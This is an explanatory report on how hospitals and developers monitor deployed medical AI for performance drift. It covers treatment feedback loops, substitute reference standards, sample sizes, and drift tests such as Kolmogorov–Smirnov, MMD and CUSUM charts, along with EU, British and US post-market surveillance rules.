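- **Doctors' choices depend only on recorded information.** Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same recorded characteristics, those whom doctors treat would have done no better or worse without treatment than those they leave untreated.
- **The distortion is constant.** Doctors may act on signs that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks, but this distorts the results by the same amount throughout. A change in the model's performance then still shows up.

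The second assumption fails if, for example, doctors begin to distrust the model and rely more on their own impressions. The method also needs enough untreated patients. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model had deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the method took much longer to detect the problem because few of those patients went untreated.

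*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several monitoring strategies for a simulated model that predicts hospital readmission. Tracking the observed PPV and its counterpart for unflagged patients, without adjusting for treatment, was the fastest method in some scenarios and among the slowest in others. Of the methods that did adjust, the most powerful checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on data from randomly assigned treatment, but with ordinary records it needs the first of the two assumptions above, which nobody can verify from the data. An alarm can also mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

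Ansari and colleagues object that Feng's methods detect a change but do not estimate how well the model now performs. They propose a correction:

true PPV = observed PPV + (events prevented because of the model / patients flagged)

In the example above, this gives 20% + 30/100 = 50%. Nobody can observe the 30 prevented events, so the researchers estimate them from how many more patients have been treated since the model was introduced and how much the treatment helps. If every alert leads to one extra treatment and the estimated benefit is wrong by 10 percentage points, the corrected PPV will also be wrong by 10 points. The correction assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. It also covers only one prediction per patient, so it does not fit a model like Epic's that keeps updating its score. So far the evidence for it comes from simulations.

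A simpler approach is to add treatment to the model as another input. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can backfire. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn that treatment raises the risk.

Random withholding is the most trustworthy remedy where it is safe. Where it is not, a hospital has to rely on assumptions about its doctors' behaviour, and it should at least record how often they act on alerts, as Balcarcel and colleagues recommend. If the PPV falls while doctors respond to more alerts and fewer patients deteriorate, the model may well be succeeding, but if nothing else has changed, drift is the more likely explanation.

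### Substitutes for a reference standard

When no definitive answer exists, monitors can turn to four substitutes, listed here from most to least trustworthy.

**Expert review of a random sample** comes first because it includes patients whom the AI cleared, and the experts can work without seeing its output. However, when a disease is rare, even a low rate of expert error can greatly distort the AI's measured sensitivity. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the experts find all 20 but also wrongly diagnose 1% of the healthy patients, about 10. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 18 of the 20 and perhaps 1 of the 10 misdiagnosed patients. Its sensitivity will appear to be 19 out of 30, or about 63%. Having a second expert check every positive diagnosis would remove much of this error.

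**Later tests and referrals** can reveal misses that no expert could see at the time, and they cost little if the records are linked. But the results arrive late and are subject to the verification bias described above. Patients also move away or go to other hospitals. Corbin and colleagues note that a hospital may not know whether a patient died within a year unless it links its records to an outside source.

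**Disagreement between the AI and the clinician** can be detected within hours. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the AI's predictions, and local staff inspect the discrepancies. The review cautions that the extracted labels may themselves be wrong.

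Disagreement between the AI and the doctor is useful for choosing cases to review, but it is a poor measure of accuracy because it does not show who was wrong. In the head scan study described earlier, the radiology reports missed almost as many bleeds as the software did. Counting disagreements also leaves out errors that both made. These may become more common if doctors start to defer to the AI, in which case agreement would rise while care got worse.

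**The model's own confidence** can be monitored without labels. Guan and colleagues describe tracking how evenly a model spreads its probability across the possible answers, since a more even spread means less certainty. This can expose a new scanner or a corrupted data feed, but they also warn that a model can be confident and wrong. Confidence also cannot reveal pure concept drift, because the model's outputs depend only on its inputs. For example, EuroSCORE's predictions could not have shown that surgery was becoming safer.

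### How many patients it takes

Even with perfect labels, a hospital needs enough patients with the disease. The usual formula for the number of cases is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the required sample is about 138 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 2%, finding them takes about 6,900 examinations. Halving the margin would quadruple both numbers.

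The table applies this to a hospital that performs 3,000 relevant examinations a year, slightly fewer than the Danish department's rate of head scans.

| What the hospital wants to measure | Examinations needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at 7.5% prevalence, as in Denmark | 1,840 | 7 months |
| Sensitivity at 2% prevalence | 6,900 | 2.3 years |
| The same, for a group that makes up a tenth of patients | 69,000 | 23 years |
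| Sensitivity for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 | 138,000 | 46 years |

At 2% prevalence, this hospital sees 60 cases a year, so a year's data gives an estimate of sensitivity with a margin of almost 8 points in either direction. By the time it has the 138 cases needed for a 5-point margin, the developer may have replaced the software. False alarms are much easier to measure because most patients are healthy. About 140 examinations are enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 5 points, and the hospital performs that many in under three weeks.

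Performance is even harder to measure in subgroups. A group that makes up a tenth of patients would contribute about six cases a year. Even if the AI caught all six, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 54%. Yet performance can differ widely between groups. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that BEACON, a deployed model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure, had an AUROC for respiratory failure of 0.97 in patients under 50 but 0.82 in those aged 65 or older.

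Experts can review a sample of examinations instead of all of them, but this makes the estimate of the AI's sensitivity less precise. Out of 6,900 examinations at 2% prevalence, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 800 and miss 14 cases among the other 6,100. If experts reviewed all the flagged examinations and a random tenth of the rest, they would do about 1,400 reviews instead of 6,900. On average, their random sample would contain only one or two of the 14 missed cases. Nearly a quarter of the time it would contain none, and the sensitivity would appear to be 100%. If it contained three, the estimate would drop to about 81%.

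Ten hospitals of this size could together collect the 138 cases in about three months. That would give a useful average for the product, though not a figure for any single hospital.

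## Statistical detection of a change

Performance figures vary from month to month even when nothing has changed. If a hospital sees 60 patients with a disease each year and its AI system misses 10% of them, the system will average six misses a year, but three in one year and nine in the next would not be unusual. Statistical tests help a monitor decide when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. Some of these tests work without labels, which are scarce, and others make better use of the few that arrive.

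### Two separate questions

Dolin and colleagues propose treating monitoring as two hypothesis tests. Each tests the assumption that nothing important has changed (H0) against the alternative that something has (H1).

| Question | H0 | H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the data changed? | p₀ = p₁ | p₀ ≠ p₁ |
| Has performance fallen? | M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ | M₀ − M₁ > τ |

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the periods before and after deployment, p is the distribution of the data, M is a measure such as sensitivity, and τ is the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when H0 is true. The tolerance τ keeps trivial changes from raising alarms. With enough patients, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 89.5% is statistically detectable, but few hospitals would act on it.

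A hospital can also compare M₁ with a fixed minimum. This comparison suits a system that performed poorly from the first day, such as Epic's first sepsis model, because a test for decline from the system's own early results could miss the problem.

Data can change without making a model perform worse. The Israeli health organisation Clalit uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. *A global log for medical AI* reports that the shift could have affected the risk scores if the model had relied more on that test.

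Other changes in the data do matter. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a program that grades diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 50% in one ethnic group and 79% in another. If the disease were equally common in both, and the first group grew from half of patients to four fifths, overall sensitivity would fall from about 65% to 56%. The researchers trained the program only to demonstrate their methods, so readers can infer little about commercial products from its low sensitivity.

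Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same. This happens in concept drift, for example after a new guideline redefines a disease.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing the data first and testing performance only if the data have changed, which saves labels. But if the first test covers only the inputs, it can't detect pure concept drift, and the hospital would never go on to test performance. Their framework therefore includes a test for concept drift. That test needs labels, so a hospital that adopts the framework still has to collect some at regular intervals, even when its inputs look stable.

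### Tests on the inputs

For a single variable, such as age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares, at every value, the share of patients at or below that value in each period, and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ × n₁)), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of patients in the two periods. If 40% of patients were under 60 last year and 46% are this year, and no other age shows a larger gap, D is 0.06. This is below the limit of 0.086 for 500 patients in each period but above the limit of 0.030 for 4,000, so only the larger samples raise an alarm. An alarm therefore depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the change, and the test does not measure whether the change is harmful.

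Testing variables one at a time can miss changes in how they go together. It is also useless for the raw pixels of an image. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles many variables at once. Software first reduces each image to a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A formula called a kernel then gives every pair of images a similarity score, and the test combines the averages:

MMD² = similarity within the old set + similarity within the new set − 2 × similarity between the sets

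If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel. If the new images resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones, the result is positive. To see how large a result could arise by chance, the computer pools the images, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a result at least as large as the real one, the test raises an alarm.

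Both tests assume that the patients in each period are independent and come from one stable distribution. The mix of patients changes with the seasons, so a comparison of January with July may raise an alarm every year. Unless the relationship between inputs and disease has stayed the same, the lack of an alarm from an input test is not evidence that accuracy has held, and whether that relationship has changed cannot be determined from the inputs alone.

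### Tests on the outputs

A monitor can apply the same tests to the system's answers, or simply count how many patients the system flags. This takes little effort and ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect the answers. In the Danish emergency department, a daily count would have shown, without any labels, that RAPID ICH was raising about three times as many flags as expected.

It would not have revealed the reason. More flags can mean more disease or more false alarms. One method, black box shift estimation, resolves the ambiguity by assuming pure label shift, so that the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Then:

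prevalence = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The program flagged 258 of the 844 Danish scans (30.6%). With the sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 94.3% from its clearance, the formula gives a prevalence of 30%, but the true figure was 7.5%. The method failed because the specificity had changed, and a hospital that trusted it would have overestimated its number of bleeds fourfold.

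Output tests can also miss a real problem. If a disease starts to look different on scans, a system may keep flagging the same share of patients while flagging more of the wrong ones.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

If a system gives calibrated probabilities, a monitor can estimate its accuracy without labels. For example, a system might flag 200 of 1,000 patients, with an average predicted risk of 60%, and clear the other 800, with an average predicted risk of 2%. The monitor would then expect 120 of the flagged patients and 16 of the cleared patients to have the condition. The estimated PPV is 60%, and the estimated sensitivity is 120 out of 136, or 88%.

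This method depends on the model's calibration. If better treatment elsewhere in the hospital halves the real risk of the flagged patients, their predicted risk may not change. The estimated PPV would then stay at 60% while the true PPV fell to 30%. In the long-run studies described earlier, calibration was usually what got worse, so the method is least reliable for the most common kind of deterioration.

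Researchers have developed more elaborate versions, some of which estimate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that such estimates go wrong whenever a change affects errors but not the stand-in for them, or the reverse. They also trained a separate program to predict the size of a chest X-ray model's error on each image, but it explained only 6–8% of the variation.

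### Experiments on clinical data

Researchers could test these methods on the arrival of COVID-19, a large change with a known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at one hospital group in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. The Canadian team tracked the AUROC of a model that detected 14 findings on the images. It also used MMD tests to compare samples of 500 images from different months, running the tests on compressed images, on the model's outputs and on the two combined.

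The AUROC barely moved when COVID-19 arrived, but the combined test signalled a change after some delay, and signalled again at the end of the first wave. The stable AUROC does not prove that the model coped well with the pandemic, because COVID-19 was not one of the model's 14 findings and the labels came from software that read the radiology reports.

Kore and colleagues then created artificial changes by adding patients of one kind. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. The reason for this difference is unknown. With 500 images, the test did not detect even a 50% increase in men. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months.

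The team nevertheless argues for input tests even where labels are available, because a change in the mix of patients can make a review sample unrepresentative. For example, a system might be wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women. A hospital whose patients are 90% men reviews 90 men and 10 women each month and finds an error rate of 11%. If the proportions reverse and the hospital keeps reviewing 90 men and 10 women, it will still find 11%, although the true rate is now 19%.

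Results on hospital records were more mixed. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then ran an MMD test on its outputs. The test detected differences between age groups and between patients from nursing homes and other patients. It also detected a difference when a model trained at community hospitals was applied to academic ones, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, D-dimer and BNP.

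It did not detect a switch to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. It also did not detect COVID-19 when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. A rolling 14-day window did show a shift in April 2020, during the first wave, which suggests that averaging over a long period can hide a short disturbance.

Some of the detected shifts came with large losses in the model's performance for particular patient groups. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. Subasri and colleagues examined many groups, so some of the falls may be due to chance, but losses this large would matter to those patients.

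Badea and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether alarms indicate harm. They used two public chest X-ray models and altered 2,000 images in 30 ways, such as changing the contrast or adding blur. An MMD test on the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, both tests raised alarms 3–7% of the time.

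They also changed the internal representation in directions that the model's final layer does not use. All 18 outputs stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places, so the change could not have harmed any patient. The test on the representation raised an alarm every time, and the test on the outputs never did.

Which test is better depends on the purpose. In Badea and colleagues' experiment, shifts in the outputs best predicted increases in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, while the MMD test on the representation best predicted losses in AUROC. The models' average AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 the team had set in advance. Two better models gave the same result when the team altered only what the final layer does not use. All the image changes were artificial, so the 97% and 52% are not estimates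 of how often such alarms would occur in a hospital.

These experiments support collecting labels when an input or output test raises an alarm, but they do not support treating the test's result as proof that a system has or has not become worse.

### The CUSUM chart

When labels do arrive, they often come one patient at a time. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart uses each one immediately instead of waiting for the end of the month or year. The method comes from factory quality control, and surgeons use it to monitor complications. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the version for outcomes that either happen or do not:

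S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t), starting from S₀ = 0

The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h. The weight w_t is the logarithm of how much more likely the latest result would be if the system had become worse. Here is the calculation for a system that normally misses 10% of patients with a disease, where the hospital wants to know if the rate has risen to 20%:

- **After a miss:** w = ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.693
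- **After a hit:** w = ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118

Patients without the disease do not change S. Starting from zero, one miss raises S to 0.693, and six hits in a row bring it back to zero. With h = 3, five misses in a row would trigger an alarm, as would a longer run with unusually many misses.

At a miss rate of 10%, the average step is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.037, so the chart tends to fall. At 20%, it is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = +0.044, so the chart tends to rise. Dividing the limit by the average rise (3 / 0.0444) gives a first-order estimate of the delay, about 68 patients with the disease. An exact calculation gives an average closer to 53, because S cannot go below zero. This floor also keeps a long run of good results from hiding a later run of bad ones, as can happen with a plain running total.

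The older Shewhart chart tests each period's data separately, usually raising an alarm when a figure is more than three standard deviations from its average. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that this wastes information from earlier periods, especially when the change is small. For a hospital with five cases a month, the Shewhart rule would raise an alarm after three misses in one month. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, an alarm would take 17 months on average, compared with about 11 for the CUSUM chart. Both charts would give a false alarm roughly once in ten years.

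Dolin and colleagues class control charts as heuristics because people often set the limits by experience, without formal guarantees. But *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a formal guarantee for the CUSUM chart, which has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change among all methods with the same average time between false alarms. The proof assumes that patients are independent and that both miss rates are known.

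A hospital has to choose the chart's weights without knowing what the new miss rate will be. The chart above tends to rise only if the miss rate exceeds about 14.5%, so it could take years to signal an increase from 10% to 14%. The hospital can instead choose weights for a rise from 10% to 15%, but the first-order delay then grows from 68 patients to about 245.

Patients also differ in how hard they are to diagnose. A tiny bleed is easier to miss than a large one, so a hospital that begins to receive more tiny bleeds would see more misses even if the program had not changed. A risk-adjusted chart gives each patient an expected probability of a miss, p, and tests whether the odds of a miss have been multiplied by R. The weight is ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) after a miss and ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) after a hit. Cordier and colleagues used this method to follow 45 surgeons in Lyon through 10,974 operations.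 To use it on an AI system, somebody would first need a credible model of which cases are hard.

Late labels add to the delay. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated 33 days of gradual drift for a mental health classifier. Precision (PPV) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. A detector that used labels worked when they arrived immediately and lagged when they arrived a week late. When they arrived a month late, it never raised an alarm before the simulation ended, as would be expected, since almost none of the labels would have arrived by then. For many diseases, labels take longer than a month to arrive.

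### False alarms and pooled data

Raising the limit h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Halme and Koivunen give e^h as a minimum for the average interval between false alarms. For h = 3 that minimum is 20 patients, but the actual average in this example is about 630 patients with the disease. The interval grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows in proportion to h. Adding 2.3 to the limit makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer and adds about 52 patients to the delay.

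Pooling data across hospitals shortens the wait. The table uses the hospital from the previous section, which has 60 patients with the disease each year. It assumes that the miss rate doubles at every hospital at once, as it might after a faulty update.

| Chart | Delay in patients | Delay in time | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, h = 3 | 68 | 14 months | About 10 years |
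| Ten hospitals pooled, h = 3 | 68 | 6 weeks | About 1 year |
| Ten hospitals pooled, h = 5.3 | 119 | 10 weeks | Over 10 years |

The pooled chart accumulates 68 patients ten times faster, but false alarms are also ten times as frequent. With the higher limit, false alarms are about as rare as at a single hospital, and the delay is still only ten weeks instead of 14 months.

Pooling works badly when the fault is at one site. If one hospital buys a scanner that doubles its miss rate to 20% and the other nine stay at 10%, the pooled miss rate is 11%. The pooled chart's average step is then −0.029, so it tends to fall, much as it would with no fault. The affected hospital's own chart would probably raise an alarm within about 14 months, while the pooled chart might not raise one for years.

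The obvious solution is to keep both kinds of chart, but ten separate charts that each produce one false alarm every ten years will together produce about one a year. Statisticians can also combine the charts instead of the patients. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015), which lists hospital management among its applications, adds up transformed scores from the individual data streams. The shortest possible detection delay depends on what fraction of the streams the change affects. If the sites do not start with similar miss rates, each needs its own baseline before anyone combines the results.

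### The effect of many tests

A hospital that wants to protect every group of patients will run many tests. If it tests 20 independent subgroups each week at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 64%. Even a single test repeated weekly has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if each week's data are new.

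The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 20 subgroups and test each at 0.25%. This limits the chance of any false alarm to about 5% a week, but it makes real changes harder to detect. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 500 patients in each period, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 8.6 to 11.6 percentage points. The increase is largest for the subgroups with the fewest patients, which were already the hardest to monitor.

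Dolin and colleagues instead recommend methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This is less strict, but a hospital that can investigate ten alarms may accept that one will be false. Some of these methods, such as SAFFRON, work when new tests keep arriving over time.

A British trial of monitoring software shows how easily the problem arises. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images at two National Health Service trusts. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the software. Each trust kept its images, and the software shared only summary results.

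The team used a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart for each finding a product could report, to check whether the odds of a positive answer had doubled or halved. The charts tracked the products' outputs and needed no labels. The team ran 5,000 simulations to set each chart's alarm limit so that the chance of a false alarm was about 5%. Among 898 X-rays at the first trust, four findings raised an alarm. One product reported more cases of a type of lung opacity and fewer of two changes in the aorta, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest.

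Nobody had updated either product during the study. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts and that some of the signals may be due to chance. If each product reported 20 findings, with a chart for each direction, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four alarms.

The same study tested the images for unusual features and flagged 78 of the 898. Most of the flagged images had a real problem, such as poor positioning, so the test may be useful for quality control. But the number flagged is not evidence of drift, because the team set the threshold so that slightly under a tenth of scans would exceed it even if nothing changed. The second trust produced no comparable results because the software deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them.

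## What developers must do

The law in the European Union, Great Britain and the United States requires developers, to varying degrees, to keep collecting evidence about a medical device after it goes on sale and to act on that evidence. Regulators call this duty post-market surveillance. It is older than medical AI and covers hip implants as well as software. No law in these places requires anyone to run a particular statistical test on a medical AI system.

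The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, sets the most detailed requirements for developers. Articles 83 to 86 require every developer to run a surveillance system, proportionate to the device's risk, throughout the device's lifetime.

### The steps of a surveillance system

The developer must start by writing a plan. Under Article 84 and an annex to the regulation, the plan must set out what information the developer will collect, how it will investigate complaints, and which indicators and thresholds it will use to decide when to reconsider whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. For a program that detects brain bleeds, the indicators might be the share of scans flagged at each hospital, the number of complaints per 10,000 scans, and the program's sensitivity in a sample of scans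 that experts have re-read.

Developers must then actively collect data rather than wait for complaints. The sources include user feedback, incident records, the scientific literature, registries and public information about similar devices. Information about similar devices is easy to overlook. For instance, after the Danish study linked RAPID ICH's false alarms to calcium deposits, the makers of rival bleed detectors had good reason to check their own programs on scans showing such deposits.

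Developers must investigate each complaint individually. If a radiologist writes that the program missed a bleed, the developer has to find out which version was running, get the scan if the hospital can share it, and run the program on it again. The cause may be a software fault or a badly positioned patient, or the miss may be one of those expected even when the program works as described. The developer must also decide whether the event is serious enough to report to a regulator.

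One miss proves little, so the developer has to look for trends. Article 88 requires it to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious on their own, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The developer itself specifies the expected frequency, the observation period and the statistical method.

Suppose a program misses 400 bleeds a month across all its customers, and hospitals report one miss in 40. The developer will receive about 10 complaints a month. If complaints arrive independently, the developer will get 16 or more by chance in about 5% of months, so 16 is a reasonable alarm level.

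| Bleeds missed in a month | Share reported | Expected complaints | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (normal) | 2.5% | 10 | 5% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 12.5 | 19% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 20 | 84% |
| 800 | 1.25% | 10 | 5% |

The chart would probably show a doubling of misses within a month or two, but it would be slow to show a 25% increase. Complaint counts also depend on people's willingness to complain, not only on the product's errors. In the last row, misses have doubled but radiologists have become half as likely to report them, so the developer sees nothing unusual.

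A post-market clinical follow-up can fill this gap. The developer actively collects clinical data, for example by paying experts at ten hospitals to re-read a random sample of scans every quarter. This is the step most likely to produce a figure for sensitivity. The plan must include such a follow-up or a justification for leaving it out.

If the evidence shows a problem, the developer must take corrective action and inform the authorities. It might warn users, rewrite the instructions, fix the software or withdraw a version.

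Finally, the developer writes periodic reports, on a schedule that depends on the device's risk class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second lowest of four. The developer must update the report at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least every year for class IIb and III devices. For class I, the developer updates a simpler report when necessary. The full report gives conclusions about benefits and risks, the main findings of the follow-up, sales volume, and an estimate of the number and kind of patients the device serves. The law does not require a current figure for sensitivity or specificity.

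### What a developer can see without the hospital's help

A developer has its own records and its customers' complaints, but any other information it gets depends on how the hospital installs the product. A cloud service handles every scan, while a program on the hospital's own server may send nothing back to the developer.

If the contract and privacy law allow it, a developer can count scans, crashes and flags without asking the hospital for anything more. The file that accompanies a scan usually gives the scanner model and the patient's age, so the developer could notice if a hospital used an adult product on children. The developer could also compare hospitals, which no single hospital can do. If most other hospitals had the expected number of flags and the Danish department had three times as many, the developer would have had good reason to contact the department.

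The developer would still need the radiologists' conclusions to find out whether the extra flags were correct, and neither the Medical Device Regulation nor the AI Act gives it a right to patients' diagnoses. The developer also can't see how people use the output. For example, counting flags would not reveal that night staff had begun to treat an unflagged scan as an all-clear. Participants in a workshop described in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* wanted surveillance to detect when use departs from the intended purpose. The report was published by the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and devices, but is not its policy.

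A developer can also repeat its original tests. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose this for certain devices that adapt their outputs as they analyse new data. Repeating the tests takes little work because the data already have labels, and devices that prove stable would be tested less often. The repeat tests would detect changes in the software but not in the patients. A program that never changes will normally give the same answers to the same scans, however badly it does on new ones. Coleman and Pencina also allow for further tests on hospitals' own data, which would be essential for detecting that kind of drift.

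### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers high-risk AI in many fields, including employment, education and migration. Most AI-enabled medical devices will count as high-risk because a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products under EU law, has to check them before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that some devices that developers can certify themselves, such as certain class I products, may not count as high-risk.

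Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to monitor a high-risk system throughout its lifetime. Much of this repeats medical device law. The main addition is that the developer must be able to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Where relevant, the developer must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Developers of medical devices may build this into the surveillance plan they already have.

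In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act to postpone its requirements for high-risk systems. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason. The requirements for systems in fields such as employment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

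On the most natural reading, Article 72's monitoring duty does not apply to any medical devices until August 2028. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 72 is in a different chapter, whose general start date was 2 August 2026, but the rule that makes a medical device "high-risk", and so subject to Article 72, is in one of the postponed sections.

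Even then, the Act will not cover many devices, because a system already on the market by that date comes under it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if even one unit was lawfully on the market by then, the developer may go on selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, so the Act may eventually cover devices made for some public hospitals.

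The exemption could discourage useful updates, because retraining an ageing bleed detector that is otherwise exempt might bring it under the Act. It is also hard to define a significant change for AI. At the MHRA's workshop, which dealt with the same term in British rules, participants agreed that several small updates could together alter a device's risks, but could not say when their combined effect should trigger a new assessment.

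The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Omnibus instead gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, and guidance does not bind developers in the same way.

### Whether medical devices will stay under the AI Act

So far, their position has not changed. The Act divides product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. Only a handful of articles apply directly to products in Section B, and Article 72 is not among them. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move all the Section A laws to Section B, but the final text moved only machinery. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe expressed disappointment, as it had wanted developers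 to meet the AI requirements through device law alone.

The Omnibus did create a narrower exception. The Commission may limit certain requirements of the AI Act where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It may limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which do not include Article 72.

A separate reform could go further. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify device law and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) explains that the change would move medical devices to Section B of that list. The Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its revisions largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's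 *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are paid to carry out such checks. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

Moving devices to Section B would change surveillance less than the lobbying might suggest. Developers would still have to plan, investigate, follow up and report under Articles 83 to 86. They would no longer have explicit duties to check continued compliance with the AI Act and to look at interactions with other AI systems, unless the EU wrote equivalents into device law.

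### Great Britain

Great Britain's post-market surveillance rules took effect on 16 June 2025 as an amendment to its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Like the EU's rules, they require a written plan, trend reporting and periodic reports. They apply to devices with either a European or a British conformity mark. The MHRA summarises the changes as more formal planning, stronger reporting obligations and clearer expectations for managing risks and correcting faults. Northern Ireland follows EU device law instead.

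The rules cover devices in general, and how they apply to AI is still being worked out. Participants in the February 2026 workshop tried applying them to real products, including Eye2Gene, a research tool that analyses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. These diseases are rare and take a long time to diagnose, so the developer would receive few confirmed cases each year, and a surveillance plan suited to a bleed detector would produce almost no information about Eye2Gene.

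Participants also discussed changes that would not appear in a model's accuracy figures. A new screen layout or a shifted decimal point could lead a doctor to misread a correct result. A developer that monitored only the model would miss such misreadings, which is a good reason for the rules to cover user feedback as well as performance.

### The United States

The FDA relies more on requiring developers to respond to problems. Its quality-system rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require developers to collect feedback, investigate complaints, analyse the data and correct the causes of problems. Developers must also report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. But for most devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, developers have no general duty to measure accuracy in use or report it to the FDA periodically.

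The FDA can impose more on an individual device. When it authorises a new type of device, it can set special requirements for that type, and it can attach follow-up studies to the approval of the highest-risk products. For devices already on sale, it can use section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to order the developer to carry out surveillance. The device has to be in one of the two higher of three risk classes and meet one of these conditions:

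- its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health
- the FDA expects significant use in children
- it stays in the body for more than a year
- it sustains or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility

A bleed detector might well meet the first condition. Once the FDA issues an order, the developer has 30 days to submit a plan and must begin surveillance within 15 months of the order. The FDA generally can't require more than three years of surveillance without the developer's agreement, except for devices used in children.

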